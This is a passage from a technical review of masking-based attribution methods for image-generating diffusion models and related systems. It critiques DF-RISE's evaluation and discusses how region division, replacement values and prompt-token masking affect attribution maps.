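Park and colleagues report no error bars, so it is unclear whether these differences are larger than chance. Petsiuk and colleagues, by comparison, gave standard deviations over three runs of RISE. The random ranking offers a rough substitute for error bars. Deleting a random 30% of the pixels leaves the same sort of image as restoring a random 70%, so if both tests fill in missing pixels the same way, the two areas for the random ranking should differ only by chance. They differ by 0.014. A single difference is a poor estimate of the noise, but the advantages of DF-RISE and DF-CAM over the random ranking are at least three times as large.

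A harder problem is that it's unclear what the areas measure. FID passes two sets of images through a classifier, summarizes each set's features by their mean and covariance, and returns the distance between the summaries. A single picture has no covariance, so FID can't properly compare one altered picture with its original. One could pool the 1,000 altered pictures at each stage of deletion and compare them with the 1,000 originals. That would be a proper use of FID, but it would only measure whether the two groups resemble each other. The score wouldn't change if two altered pictures each came to look like the other's original instead of their own. Pooling also can't be the whole explanation, because Park and colleagues plot FID curves for one picture of the astronaut on Mars, and they don't say how they computed them. They also don't explain how curves on axes that run up to 600 turn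 into areas below 1. Dividing every curve by the same constant would be harmless, but dividing each by its own maximum would remove real differences between the methods.

Park and colleagues describe deleting parts of the image in order of importance and scoring the perturbed image against the original, but they don't specify whether the network runs again after each deletion. The test gives some evidence of what the network used only if it does. Otherwise, the test measures only how quickly a picture stops resembling the original as parts of it are blanked out, and a map that marked conspicuous objects would do well even if the network had never relied on them. Each picture also has 30 DF-RISE maps from different steps, and the paper doesn't identify which of them supplied the ranking.

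### The variants

To show that their design choices mattered, Park and colleagues replaced the structure term with other similarity functions, and then replaced the element-wise masks with those of RISE:

| Version of DF-RISE | Deletion area (high is good) | Insertion area (low is good) |
|---|---|---|
| Structure term, element-wise masks | 0.8042 | 0.5933 |
| FID as similarity | 0.6247 | 0.6250 |
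| Cosine similarity | 0.6166 | 0.5850 |
| Contrast term | 0.6051 | 0.7563 |
| RISE masks | 0.6553 | 0.6397 |

On deletion, the versions with FID, cosine similarity and the contrast term all score below the random ranking's 0.6553, and only the version with the structure term scores above it. On insertion, cosine similarity does better than the structure term by 0.008, which is within the 0.014 gap. All four versions use the same kind of mask, so the entire advantage of DF-RISE on deletion depends on the formula for comparing two noise estimates.

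That would be a striking result, but the formulas make it hard to accept without more detail. The structure term is a correlation, which is the cosine similarity of two sets of numbers after subtracting each set's mean. Noise estimates already have means close to zero. Unless masking shifts the mean a great deal, the structure term and cosine similarity should give nearly the same score for every mask, and therefore nearly the same map. Even the "contrast" term, as the paper writes it, contains the covariance of the two outputs, and it equals the correlation when their standard deviations match. Yet the deletion areas are 0.80, 0.62 and 0.61. The published description leaves open two explanations. The structure term may have been computed in small windows and averaged, as is common for SSIM, and the cosine over the whole output, in which case the windows would explain the difference. Or there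 may have been too few masks, and the maps differ by chance.

The deletion area for RISE masks, 0.6553, matches that of the random ranking to four decimal places, and the insertion areas differ by only 0.0014. If these figures are correct, RISE's coarse masks produced a map no more informative than a random ranking, although the same kind of mask works well on classifiers and should suffer less from sampling error. The table may instead contain a copying error. In either case, the result is weak support for the claim that element-wise masks suit diffusion models better.

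Park and colleagues also compare the variants by looking at their maps for the astronaut example. They fault the cosine map for missing Mars and favour the structure map because it highlights all the elements of the prompt. This standard rewards plausibility, whereas a faithful map would leave Mars dark if the network had not needed that area at that step.

### The case against LIME

LIME also removes parts of the image at random. It divides the image into segments, then fits a linear model that predicts the score from which segments are present, and uses each segment's coefficient as its importance. Park and colleagues object that the map's quality depends heavily on the segmentation. The highlighted area can only follow the segment borders, and they add that the map shows no relative differences in strength. Petsiuk and colleagues had similarly complained that LIME's segments may not capture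 the right regions.

The point about borders is correct, because LIME cannot tell half the horse from a strip of grass when one segment contains both. The point about strength holds only within a segment, since the coefficients differ between segments even when the map is displayed with uniform highlighting.

The scores don't show that segmentation caused LIME's poor result, because LIME also differs from DF-RISE in how it turns scores into importance. The paper also doesn't specify how many samples LIME used, which similarity function it used, or which image it segmented. The choice of image matters because an early latent is mostly noise and has no useful edges. Running DF-RISE's scoring on LIME's segments would have separated the effect of segmentation from these other differences.

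LIME's worse-than-random result is also strange. A useless map should match the random ranking, and one that does worse on both tests seems to rank the important parts last. On the ResNet50 classifier, where a low deletion area and a high insertion area are good, LIME was only moderately worse than RISE (0.122 against 0.108 for deletion, 0.694 against 0.727 for insertion) and slightly better than Grad-CAM on both.

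The pattern of deletion may partly explain why LIME does worse than the random baseline. LIME ranks by segment, so it removes compact blocks, whereas a random ranking removes scattered pixels. Removing 10% of a picture as one block leaves the rest intact, but removing 10% as scattered dots disturbs every object in it and is likely to raise FID faster. DF-RISE ranks element by element, so it could benefit from the same effect. A fairer baseline would scatter or clump its deletions in the same way as the map it is compared with.

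### A later comparison, and what the numbers support

Yadeta's (2025) master's thesis at Addis Ababa University, *Attribution Methods for Explainability of Predictive and Deep Generative Diffusion Models*, compares the same methods on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with a new one, DiffuSAGE, which assigns importance to prompt words. In this comparison, a high insertion area and a low deletion area are good.

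| Method | Insertion area | Deletion area |
|---|---|---|
| DiffuSAGE | 0.8200 | 0.5500 |
| DF-RISE | 0.7297 | 0.6147 |
| LIME | 0.7023 | 0.6347 |
| DF-CAM | 0.6925 | 0.6041 |

DF-RISE is still ahead of LIME on both measures, but only by 0.027 and 0.020. DF-CAM, which had the best insertion score in the original study, has the worst one here. Yadeta removes and restores words of the prompt, while DF-RISE and DF-CAM rank parts of the image, so this is not a replication. Turning their maps into a ranking of words takes an extra step that could favour a method designed for words. The table has no random baseline or error bars, so we can't tell from it whether any of the older methods beats chance.

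Park and colleagues concede that varied prompts challenge the robustness of their approach, that the maps still need refinement, and that identifying visual concepts in the pictures is partly subjective. They don't report a test with randomized weights, which many classifier methods have failed.

If the arrows are right, the scores support only the claim that, for one model and 1,000 captions, deleting pixels in DF-RISE's order raised FID sooner than deleting them at random. Concluding that the model used those regions would also require that the network ran again after each deletion. Even then, the scores would only show which regions mattered to the picture as a whole, because neither the target nor FID singles out the doctor, the horse or any other choice.

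## Dividing the image into regions

Park and colleagues compared DF-RISE with LIME, but the two methods divide the image differently and also use different scoring formulas, so the comparison couldn't separate the effects of these differences. Later studies of classifiers vary the division and the formula separately, and in those studies the division often matters more.

### Elements, grids, superpixels and objects

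Scoring single elements, as DF-RISE does, requires no assumption about the shape of the important area. If the network relies on a thin diagonal streak, only a very fine map can show it. But this method takes many masks.

A grid like the one in RISE is simple and doesn't depend on the picture, but its lines cut through objects. Two seeds or two denoising steps get the same regions, so one can average or subtract their maps. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025), which looks for misleading cues in image classifiers, notes that coarse cells suit cues spread over a wide area and fine cells suit local ones, although very small cells give noisy scores. It recommends trying both sizes.

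Superpixels are connected patches of similar pixels. A common algorithm, SLIC, starts with a chosen number of centres, assigns each pixel to the centre closest to it in position and colour, recalculates the centres, and repeats until the assignments stabilize. The patches follow visible edges, so people can recognize what they cover. But pixels of similar colour can affect the network's output by different amounts, and a brown horse in front of a brown fence may end up in the same patch as the fence.

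A segmentation model can instead supply a mask for each object. The map then has few regions, and they correspond to things people have names for. This works only if the segmentation model finds everything that matters.

Segmentation is harder for diffusion models than for classifiers because an early latent has no edges for SLIC to follow and no objects for a segmentation model to detect. If we segment a finished picture of a horse and shrink the outlines to the latent grid, a map of the first step will show a horse-shaped patch even though the latent doesn't contain a horse yet. A reader might take the patch as evidence that the network already represented the horse at that step. Segmenting the clean image implied at the current step avoids this, but early implied images are blurry. Using grid cells as the regions avoids both problems, which is a good reason to use them for early steps.

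### LIME's regression over regions

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME as a way to approximate a complicated model with a simple one in the neighbourhood of a single input. For images, the simple model is usually the linear one mentioned earlier, in which each region's weight is its importance:

g(z) = b + w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w_K·z_K

Each z is 1 if the mask keeps that region and 0 if it removes it. LIME draws random masks, runs the original model on each masked image to get a score f(z), and chooses the weights that minimize

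Σ π(z)·(f(z) − g(z))²

The factor π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²) shrinks as the distance D between the masked image and the original grows, so lightly masked images count more. To keep explanations short, Ribeiro and colleagues first select a limited number of regions (10 in their demonstration) and then fit weights only for those.

The earlier examples with the meadow image used ten different masks, from everything removed (0.10) through grass alone (0.60) to everything kept (1.00). Fitting the linear model to those ten scores, with equal weight on each, gives

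g = 0.09 + 0.55·grass + 0.20·fence + 0.10·sky + 0.05·horse

This reproduces eight of the scores to within 0.01 and the other two to within 0.04. RISE would rank the regions in the same order, but the regression accounts for which other regions each mask kept, which RISE's averages do not.

The meadow scores suit LIME because the regions' effects are nearly additive. Ribeiro and colleagues warn that there may be no faithful linear model if the original model is strongly nonlinear even close to the input. They also point out that no set of superpixels can explain why a classifier labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", because that behaviour doesn't depend on any particular region. The same may be true of a generated picture's overall palette.

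### Why larger regions need fewer masks

The earlier estimate of how many masks DF-RISE needs comes from a calculation for an idealized case, in which K units each add the same amount w to the score and each of N random masks keeps each unit with probability ½. A unit's estimated effect is the average score of the masks that keep it minus the average score of the masks that remove it.

The difference is w on average, but the other units come and go at random too. Each contributes a variance of w²/4, so a single score has a variance of about K·w²/4. Each of the two averages covers about N/2 masks and has a variance of K·w²/(2N). Subtracting one from the other adds their variances, for a total of K·w²/N. The standard error of the estimated effect is therefore about

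w·√(K/N)

Getting the standard error down to w/2, half the size of the effect, takes N = 4K masks:

| Division | Units | Masks needed |
|---|---|---|
| Single elements of a 64-by-64 latent grid | 4,096 | 16,384 |
| 7-by-7 grid | 49 | 196 |

If the target is the noise estimate at one step, each mask takes one pass through the network. If the target is the finished picture and 20 steps remain, each mask takes 20 passes, so the same precision requires 327,680 passes for single elements and 3,920 for the grid.

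Regression can be more accurate than simple averaging. In the idealized case, LIME would recover every effect exactly from K + 1 suitable masks, because it accounts for the other units and nothing else affects the score. But real effects interact, and interactions that the linear model can't represent can distort its estimated weights. With barely more masks than weights, the errors can be larger than those from simple averaging.

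Masking larger regions also changes the output more. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (Schlegel and Hänsch, 2026) studied a model that marks flooded areas in radar images of 512 by 512 pixels. They masked one square at a time, with sides of 8, 32 or 128 pixels, and found that importance scores fell as the squares got smaller. A score of 0.1 may therefore mean something quite different on a fine map than on a coarse one.

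### How merging and splitting change the ranking

Using larger regions means that everything inside a region gets the same score. Take the weights from the meadow fit and suppose that they simply add up when regions merge and divide equally when a region splits:

| Division | Scores, highest first |
|---|---|
| Original four regions | grass 0.55, fence 0.20, sky 0.10, horse 0.05 |
| Horse and grass merged | horse and grass 0.60, fence 0.20, sky 0.10 |
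| Grass split into three | fence 0.20, three pieces of grass 0.18 each, sky 0.10, horse 0.05 |

The network behaves identically in all three rows. In the second row, the horse is as bright as the grass, although almost all of the effect comes from the grass. In the third row, the fence ranks first, although the grass as a whole matters nearly three times as much.

Adding up the scores of all the pieces of grass before comparing the total with the fence's score would correct the third row. The second row can't be corrected once the scores have been computed, because the masks never separated the horse from the grass. Schlegel and Hänsch had the same problem when a large square covered both a narrow river branch and the land beside it. They found that superpixels reduced the mixing, particularly when the patches were about the size of the features in the image.

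Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026), in *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, give an example where merging hid what a classifier was using. They applied LIME to a network that sorts scanned documents into types such as invoices and forms. Many of the documents carry an identification code that gives away the type, and earlier research had found that classifiers lose much of their accuracy when the codes are covered. The researchers divided the pages in two ways, with SLIC and with the boxes that text-recognition software draws around text.

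In a sample of 60 documents, the code ranked first in 15 when the regions were text boxes. With SLIC, it ranked among the top five regions in only 5 of those 15, and its average rank in the other 10 was about 39. The code is small, and Telnoff and colleagues think SLIC usually merged it with the background. A person checking the SLIC maps could easily have concluded that the classifier wasn't using the codes.

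They also ran LIME repeatedly with different random masks and measured how well the rankings agreed, with 1 meaning identical rankings. Agreement was 0.43 for Quickshift, another superpixel algorithm, 0.79 for SLIC and 0.93 for the text boxes. Cutting the rest of the page into finer and finer cells lowered it from 0.84 to 0.62, as one would expect when more regions share the same number of masks. The most repeatable division was a plain 4-by-4 grid, at 0.98. But repeatability doesn't guarantee faithfulness, and the text boxes did better than the grid on both insertion (0.764 against 0.589) and deletion (0.031 against 0.126), where a low deletion score is good. (The text of the paper gives the grid's deletion score as 0.389, apparently by mistake.)

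### Does the division matter more than the formula?

*Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality* (Pihlgren and Främling, 2024) tested over 300 pipelines built by recombining the parts of masking methods. Each pipeline had its own combination of image division, sampling scheme, number of masks and scoring formula. The tests used three image classifiers (AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-50) and 1,000 ImageNet photographs, one per class, and took close to a billion model runs.

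They compared a 7-by-7 grid with SLIC set to 49 centres, so the number of regions was about the same. They also varied how they mapped the scores back onto the image. In the per-region version, every pixel in a region gets the region's score. In the per-pixel version, each mask fades out towards the edges of its region, and a pixel gets an average of the nearby regions' scores, weighted by how strongly each region's mask covers it.

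The table gives the average symmetric relevance gain in percent, which combines two deletion runs. Higher is better. PDA averages how much the score drops when a mask removes the region, and SHAP here is a regression like LIME's that weights the masks differently.

| Division | Scores per | PDA | LIME | SHAP | RISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | region | 14.9 | 15.0 | 14.6 | 15.8 |
| Grid | pixel | 16.5 | 16.8 | 16.7 | 17.8 |
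| SLIC | region | 17.1 | 17.4 | 17.5 | 18.0 |
| SLIC | pixel | 17.6 | 18.2 | 18.3 | 18.8 |

With per-region scores, switching from the grid to SLIC adds 2.2 to 2.9 points, while the best and worst formulas in a row differ by at most 1.3. Pihlgren and Främling conclude that how the image is divided and per-pixel scoring matter more than the formula, which is usually what papers present as new. The table supports this less clearly with per-pixel scores, where SLIC's advantage shrinks to between 1.0 and 1.6 points, about the same as the spread between formulas.

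Per-pixel scoring doesn't use any extra runs of the model. Part of its benefit may come from the test, which removes pixels in order of their scores. When a whole region has one score, its pixels tie, and Pihlgren and Främling broke ties in an arbitrary order. Smoothing breaks most of the ties, so the test removes the middle of an important region before its edges.

The number of masks had a larger effect than any of this. With random masks, the RISE formula scored 16.0 at 50 masks, 22.9 at 400, and 25.6 at the full 4,000 or 8,000. LIME scored 6.8, 24.1 and 25.8. Its low score at 50 masks comes from the regression problem described above, since 49 regions and an intercept make 50 unknowns. The choice of formula can therefore matter a great deal when there are few masks, which is likely when each one requires a partial generation.

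All three models are classifiers, and the images are finished photographs with clear edges, so SLIC's advantage might not carry over to noisy latents. Pihlgren and Främling also doubt whether measures like theirs can fairly compare different types of maps.

*Efficient KernelSHAP Explanations for Patch-based 3D Medical Image Segmentation* (2026) reports a related problem with models that outline structures in medical scans. Regularly shaped regions got the best deletion-type scores, partly because they could overlap the structure that the model was outlining. Removing such a region changes the outline but reveals little about what else the model relied on. Pihlgren and Främling avoided this problem because a class score has no location. A noise estimate does have one, and blanking part of a latent is likely to change the estimate most at that spot. Schlegel and Hänsch, whose flood maps also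 have locations, excluded the masked area when they averaged the change in the output. The same rule would help in DF-RISE if the question is what the network relied on elsewhere in the image.

### Masking whole objects: PixelSHAP

*Attention, Please! PixelSHAP Reveals What Vision-Language Models Actually Focus On* (Goldshmidt, 2025) uses objects as regions. It explains models that take an image and a question and return text, so like image generators they have no single score to track. PixelSHAP first finds objects with a detector, GroundingDINO, and traces their outlines with a segmentation model, SAM. It then hides various combinations of objects, asks the question again each time, and computes the cosine similarity between text embeddings of the new answer and the original one.

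Each object's importance is its Shapley value, a quantity from game theory:

φ_i = Σ [ |S|!·(n−|S|−1)! / n! ] · [ v(S∪{i}) − v(S) ]

The sum covers every set S of the other objects, n is the number of objects, and v(S) is the similarity when only the objects in S remain visible. The sum equals the average change in similarity when object i appears, taken over every order in which the objects could be uncovered one by one. Ten objects have 1,024 combinations, so PixelSHAP hides each object once on its own and then samples some of the other combinations.

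Goldshmidt tested three ways of hiding an object. Covering its exact outline leaves a silhouette, so the model may still recognize it. Covering a rectangular box removes the silhouette but can hide parts of neighbouring objects. His own version covers the box but leaves the neighbours visible.

For the test questions, he gave GPT-4o photographs from the COCO collection together with their labelled boxes, and had it write a question about each photograph and name the object that one needs to look at to answer it. The table shows how often PixelSHAP ranked that object first, in percent:

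| Model explained | Box, neighbours visible | Exact outline | Whole box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.0-flash | 67.5 | 59.6 | 58.1 |
| GPT-4o | 60.6 | 57.6 | 53.2 |
| LLaMA-3.2-11B-Vision | 52.7 | 49.8 | 50.8 |
| LLaVA-v1.5-7B | 49.8 | 49.3 | 43.9 |

Always choosing the object nearest the centre was right 37.5% of the time, and always choosing the largest was right 22.7%. Goldshmidt reports an improvement of 23 to 30 points over choosing the central object "across models", but that range fits only GPT-4o and Gemini. The improvements for the other two models are 12 and 15 points. Neither baseline uses the model, and the study doesn't compare its method with RISE or LIME, so it doesn't show that objects work better than a grid.

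He also measured how much the answer changed when he hid the top-ranked object. Hiding the whole box changed the answer most for all four models, although the whole box was the worst at finding the named object for three of them. The box hides more of the picture, so a large change can simply mean that the mask was large.

PixelSHAP can score only what the detector finds. If the detector misses an object, that object stays visible in every run and receives no score, however much the answer depended on it. If it merges two pedestrians into one region, they share one score, and the map can't show which one mattered. Goldshmidt acknowledges that detection quality directly affects accuracy, but calls this "a configuration choice rather than a limitation" and doesn't measure how much missed or merged objects change the results.

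For a generated picture, the background is probably the most serious omission. A detector that looks for objects in the meadow image might return the horse and the fence but not the grass or the sky. The fence would then rank first with a weight of 0.20, and the grass, with a weight of 0.55, would be missing from the map. Dividing the rest of the image into grid cells would at least allow the grass to appear.

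### Does a map that matches the object's outline tell us anything?

An attribution map that uses object masks as regions will have neat outlines even if its scores are random, because the segmentation model drew the outlines before anyone ran the network being explained. The network affects only how bright each region is. The same is true of superpixels, though their outlines are less neat.

*ShapBPT* (Rashid, Amparore and colleagues, 2026) shows how this can complicate a comparison. The paper objects that once LIME has started, it can't refine a bad segmentation. ShapBPT builds a tree of regions by repeatedly merging neighbouring patches with similar colours. It then works down from the whole image, always splitting the region with the largest score, until it reaches its limit on model runs. The tree lets the method concentrate its runs on the parts of the image that seem to matter, and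 a similar approach could avoid many passes through a diffusion model.

One of Rashid and colleagues' main measures is how well a map's bright area overlaps a hand-labelled object. They concede that a network may not rely on the labelled object, but argue that this creates no bias because every method faces the same conditions. I don't think that follows, because a method whose regions match object edges has an advantage on this measure whatever the network does. When most methods gave high scores to the background for one classifier, they described those maps as "confused". Perhaps the maps were, but the classifier may have been using the background, and overlap with the object can't distinguish these cases. A preference study in which twenty people ranked ShapBPT's maps first 51% of the time has the same limit, though it is evidence that the maps look helpful.

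Overlap is informative when we know independently where the evidence is. In one experiment, Rashid and colleagues replaced the network with a formula that returns the fraction of the object's pixels still visible. Only the object can affect that score, so a faithful map has to match the object.

A faithful map has to miss the animal when the classifier relies on the background. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. It then labeled animals as wolves whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the picture. When it mistook a husky for a wolf, LIME highlighted the snow. That map would have failed if it had been scored by its overlap with the dog's outline. Before seeing any explanations, 12 of 27 people suggested that the classifier might be using snow, and afterwards 25 did.

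## Choosing masks and replacement values

To detect the classifier's reliance on snow, LIME had to replace the snow with other pixels, because a network needs a value for every pixel and can't process an image with a region left out. Every masking map therefore shows a region's effect relative to what replaced it, and a different replacement can give a different map.

### Five replacements

Suppose we want to know whether the grass in the meadow image mattered. Each common replacement tests something slightly different:

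| Replacement | What the comparison tests |
|---|---|
| Zero | The effect of a flat patch, which is black or mid-grey depending on how the software scales pixels |
| Mean colour | The effect of the grass's texture, since the patch stays green |
| Blur | The effect of fine detail, since broad shapes remain |
| Fresh noise at the right level | The effect of whatever has emerged there so far, along with the noise it emerged from |
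| Generated content | The effect of grass as opposed to something else that would fit the scene |

Ademi, Noppel and Wressnegger (2026), in *POMELO*, compared several of these replacements in LIME, using a classifier that sorts small portraits by hair colour. They scored how far each altered portrait lay from the training portraits, judging by a network's internal features:

| Pictures | Score (higher is stranger) |
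|---|---|
| Unaltered portraits | 413 |
| Generated content | 418 |
| Mean colour of each segment | 423 |
| Blur | 496 |
| Grey | 611 |
| Unrelated pictures from CIFAR-10 | 640 |
| Black | 717 |
| Pure noise | 1,388 |

By this measure, a portrait with black patches is stranger than a picture from a different dataset. The black patches also pushed the classifier towards the answer "black hair", so an attribution map made with them would partly show where a black patch looks like hair.

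Replacing a patch with its mean colour scores well, but a patch of blond hair stays blond. For this classifier, the replacement may therefore keep the hair colour that the mask should remove. This method also gave the most repeatable maps, perhaps because it changed so little.

### What a zero does to a noisy latent

The zeros that DF-RISE puts into the latent cause a problem that classifiers don't have. If the clean latent has mean 0 and variance 1, as normalization roughly aims for, and the noise also has variance 1, then the noisy latent has variance ᾱ_t + (1−ᾱ_t) = 1 at every step. Setting half the elements to zero cuts the average variance to ½. The network still receives the timestep t, but its training included no such inputs at that timestep or any other.

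Multiplying the latent by √2 would restore the average variance, but the kept elements would then have a variance of 2 and the removed ones would still have none. Flow-matching models have a similar problem because their variance is (1−t)² + t², which falls to ½ at t = ½. Zeroing half of a latent that is almost pure noise gives it the same overall variance as a half-finished one.

Zeroing also removes mostly noise, rather than picture, at the noisier steps. On the schedule of Ho and colleagues, about 92% of the variance at t = 500 is noise and 8% is picture. At t = 100, about 10% is noise and 90% is picture, so the same mask removes mainly picture.

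This matters because DF-RISE explains the noise estimate. If a network estimated the noise perfectly at every kept element and returned zero wherever the input was zero, every region would get the same score. With half the elements kept, the correlation between its masked and unmasked estimates would be √½, or about 0.71, whichever half the mask kept. A real network's map would show departures from this pattern, but some of them would be reactions to holes in the noise. Coarse masks make the same kind of holes, so the holes alone can't explain why RISE's masks did no better than a random ranking in Park and colleagues' test.

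### Three repairs

The simplest repair is to refill the removed elements with fresh noise of the correct level, √(1−ᾱ_t)·ε. Its variance should be 0.92 at t = 500 but only 0.10 at t = 100, where noise with a variance of 1 would have about ten times the correct variance. But this changes both the content and the noise, so the output may change even if the removed content didn't matter. A useful control is to keep the region's estimated content and redraw only its noise. If that changes the output just as much, the map is measuring the effect of the noise.

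Another repair is to mask the estimated clean image and then add the noise back:

1. Run the network once without a mask to get the noise estimate ε̂ and the implied clean image x̂_0.
2. Replace the region in x̂_0, for example with its mean or a blurred copy, to get x̂_0′.
3. Mix the result with the same noise estimate: x_t′ = √ᾱ_t·x̂_0′ + √(1−ᾱ_t)·ε̂.

The repair changes only the estimated content inside the region. Outside it, x_t′ is identical to x_t because x̂_0 and ε̂ together reproduce x_t exactly. All masks share the first run, so the repair needs no extra pass for each one. But early estimates are blurry, and any detail x̂_0 misses stays in ε̂, so traces of the original content can survive the mask.

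The table compares these options at t = 500. The figures are calculated, not measured; they come from the noise schedule and the same assumption about the clean latent.

| In each removed element | Picture variance | Noise variance | Average over the latent, half removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original content | 0.08 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| Zero | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Fresh noise of the correct level | 0 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
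| Blank clean image, noise added back | 0 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| New content, noise added | 0.08 | 0.92 | 1.00 |

Generated content can come from a diffusion model. In the version that Ademi and colleagues tested, the rule at each step is

x_t = M⊙x_t^orig + (1−M)⊙x_t^mask

The kept regions come from the original image, noised to the level of the current step, and the missing regions come from the generation in progress, so both have the same noise level. Ademi and colleagues give the mask soft edges, which partly undo this match, whereas hard edges would preserve it. Where M is ½, the rule averages two noise samples, and if these are independent, the average has only half the variance of either.

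The remaining fix is to mask the prompt instead of the latent. This keeps the noise level correct everywhere, but the map can only show which words mattered, not which part of the intermediate image did.

### Masking words

Deleting a word from a prompt moves every later word forward. Spingarn, Cohen and colleagues (2026) showed in *Text-to-Image Models Need Less from Text Encoders Than You Think* that text encoders record these positions. They predicted the positions of 230,000 tokens from the tokens' encoded vectors, and most of the predictions were exactly right. Image models use this information to distinguish "a white box on a black box" from "a black box on a white box". The picture may therefore change after a deletion partly because the later words have moved.

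Another option is to keep the word's position and put something neutral there, either before or after the text encoder runs. Masking before encoding tests what would happen if the user hadn't written the word, while masking after encoding tests how the image model uses that word's vector. In the second case, the other vectors may still carry some of the word's meaning, because the encoder mixes the words' meanings.

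In *Follow the Flow*, Kaplan, Toker and colleagues (2025) encoded the full prompt, then kept the vectors of chosen tokens and replaced the rest with vectors from a prompt made entirely of padding tokens, the filler that brings prompts to a fixed length. In the model FLUX-schnell, 89% of the words and set phrases had at least one token that was enough to put the item in the picture, and usually only one or two tokens were sufficient. In "San Francisco's Golden Gate Bridge", "Gate" was one such token. A map made by masking one token at a time could show little effect for "Bridge" only because "Gate" also encodes the bridge.

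Meaning also moved between separate items in about 11% of the 15,950 pairs tested. With the prompt "a pool by a table", the vector for "pool" alone produced a pool table. Masking "table" after encoding would leave that effect in place, and a map would attribute to "pool" a change that "table" caused.

Spingarn and colleagues' results suggest that this mixing may matter less than it seems. They replaced each word's vector with its average over unrelated sentences in which the word had the same position, which removed the context from the rest of the prompt. For three transformer-based models, an automated judge rated the resulting images no worse than the normal ones in at least 65% of comparisons on most benchmarks, and rated the normal images no worse in 70 to 90%. Two older models with a different architecture nearly always did worse without context. Their images were rated no worse in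 0.2% of comparisons for Stable Diffusion 2.1 and 4% for Stable Diffusion XL.

But a model that can work without context may still use it when it has some. Kaplan and colleagues collected 110 prompts that tend to produce the wrong sense of a word, such as baseball bats for "bats fly around a baseball stadium". FLUX-schnell got 94% of them wrong. After they replaced the misread item's vector with one encoded without the misleading context, the figure fell to 14%. Spingarn and colleagues tested this model too, so context can mislead even a model that often does well without it.

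### When the empty token isn't empty

Padding tokens used to replace a word can pick up information from the rest of the prompt. *Padding Tone* (2025) tested this in six text-to-image models by generating images from the words alone and from the padding alone. In LLaMA-UNet, whose text encoder was trained with the image model, the images from padding alone were much closer to the normal ones than the images from words alone (a distance of 0.48 versus 7.37). Masking every word in that model would leave most of the prompt's effect in place. In models with a frozen text encoder, such as Stable Diffusion 2 and FLUX, the padding contained almost nothing useful after encoding.

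FLUX can still add information to the padding during image generation, because it keeps updating the text vectors. When the experimenters replaced the word vectors before every attention block, leaving only the padding to guide the image, the similarity to the normal picture was 0.72. It was 0.46 with padding that had never been exposed to the prompt. The padding seemed to contribute mainly visual style. For a prompt about a cozy living room with a raccoon, it produced a cozy picture that otherwise matched the prompt poorly. Attention patterns alone suggest something similar, since *Seg4Diff* (2025) found that individual padding tokens attended to distinct parts of an image generated without a prompt.

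In models with a CLIP text encoder, information about a masked word can also remain in the token that marks the end of the prompt. With SDXL-Turbo, Kaplan and colleagues found that 62% of images generated from this token alone matched the prompt, compared with 73% for the full prompt. If the mask covers "horse" but not the end token, the image may well still contain a horse.

Qwen-Image also adds a few fixed formatting tokens after each prompt. *Text Template Tokens Are Implicit Semantic Registers in Diffusion Transformers* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) averaged these tokens' vectors over 100 prompts and substituted the average in 40 other prompts. Most images hardly changed, so the tokens seemed to carry little information about the particular prompt after encoding. Inside the image model, however, they came to hold the identity of the object. In a one-step test with the prompt "An apple",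 preventing them from attending to the image positions in the first two blocks erased the apple, while preventing them from attending to the prompt words did not. Masking the word "apple" only in deeper blocks could therefore fail to remove its influence, because the formatting tokens may already hold the object's identity.

An empty prompt isn't neutral either, since Qwen-Image responds to one with a portrait of a person. Suppose the prompt is "a doctor" and we mask "doctor". A person may still appear, so the map would attribute little of the person's presence to that word, even if the word alone would have been enough to produce one.

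A word map should use replacement vectors encoded without the original prompt, and include the padding, end and formatting tokens as separate parts to mask and score. Masking before encoding is safer for measuring what the user's word contributed, because the word then can't affect any of these tokens.

### Learning the mask: AudioGenX

One can train a small network to find a good mask instead of trying thousands of random ones. *AudioGenX* (Kang, Han and colleagues, 2025) does this for AudioGen, which generates sound from text. AudioGen produces a clip one audio token at a time rather than by diffusion, but it takes in the prompt through cross-attention, as Stable Diffusion does.

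The mask M gives each prompt token a value between 0 and 1 and multiplies its attention weights:

(softmax(QKᵀ/√d)⊙M)·V

The training has two main objectives. The factual objective is that with mask M, the model's internal vector for the next audio token should stay close to the original. The counterfactual objective is that with the opposite mask, 1−M, the vector should move far away. Written as a quantity to minimize, with e for the original vector, the loss is

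L = −cos(e, e_M) + cos(e, e_{1−M}) + α·L1(M) + β·L2(M)

The last two terms penalize large masks, since otherwise M could keep every word. Kang and colleagues train a separate mask for each audio token and average the masks over the clip or over an interval the user chooses.

The test used five-second clips generated from 1,000 captions and measured how much the masks changed an audio classifier's probability for each clip's top label. AtMan, one of the alternatives, reduces the attention to one token at a time.

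| Method | Important words kept (low is good) | Important words removed (high is good) | Average mask value |
|---|---|---|---|
| New clips without a mask | 0.128 | – | – |
| AudioGenX | 0.132 | 0.405 | 0.455 |
| AtMan | 0.195 | 0.222 | 0.497 |
| Grad-CAM on attention | 0.204 | 0.235 | 0.422 |
| Grad-CAM on audio vectors | 0.240 | 0.192 | 0.406 |
| Random mask | 0.196 | 0.195 | 0.500 |

Keeping only the words that AudioGenX marks as important changes the label's probability hardly more than regenerating the clip. Removing those words changes it much more than removing the words other methods mark. Kang and colleagues also claim that AudioGenX produces the smallest masks, but their table shows smaller ones for both Grad-CAM versions. Training with only the factual objective lowers the removal score to 0.360, and training with only the counterfactual objective lowers it to 0.385. The full method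 takes about 63 seconds per explanation, compared with 7 for AtMan.

The masks can help find errors. AudioGen produced thunder when prompted with "rain without thunder". The mask gave "thunder" 0.98 and "without" 0.07, which suggests that the negation had little effect on the output.

The comparison favours AudioGenX, however, because it optimises its masks for the same kind of masking that the test applies, and the alternatives do not. The masking is also unnatural. If the attention weights are 0.7 on "thunder" and 0.3 on "rain", removing "thunder" leaves a total of 0.3, so the layer passes on a much weaker text signal than usual. Rescaling the weights to sum to one would give "rain" all the attention, which is a different test. For a diffusion model, one would also have to choose which denoising steps to train the mask on.

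### Strange inputs or invented ones

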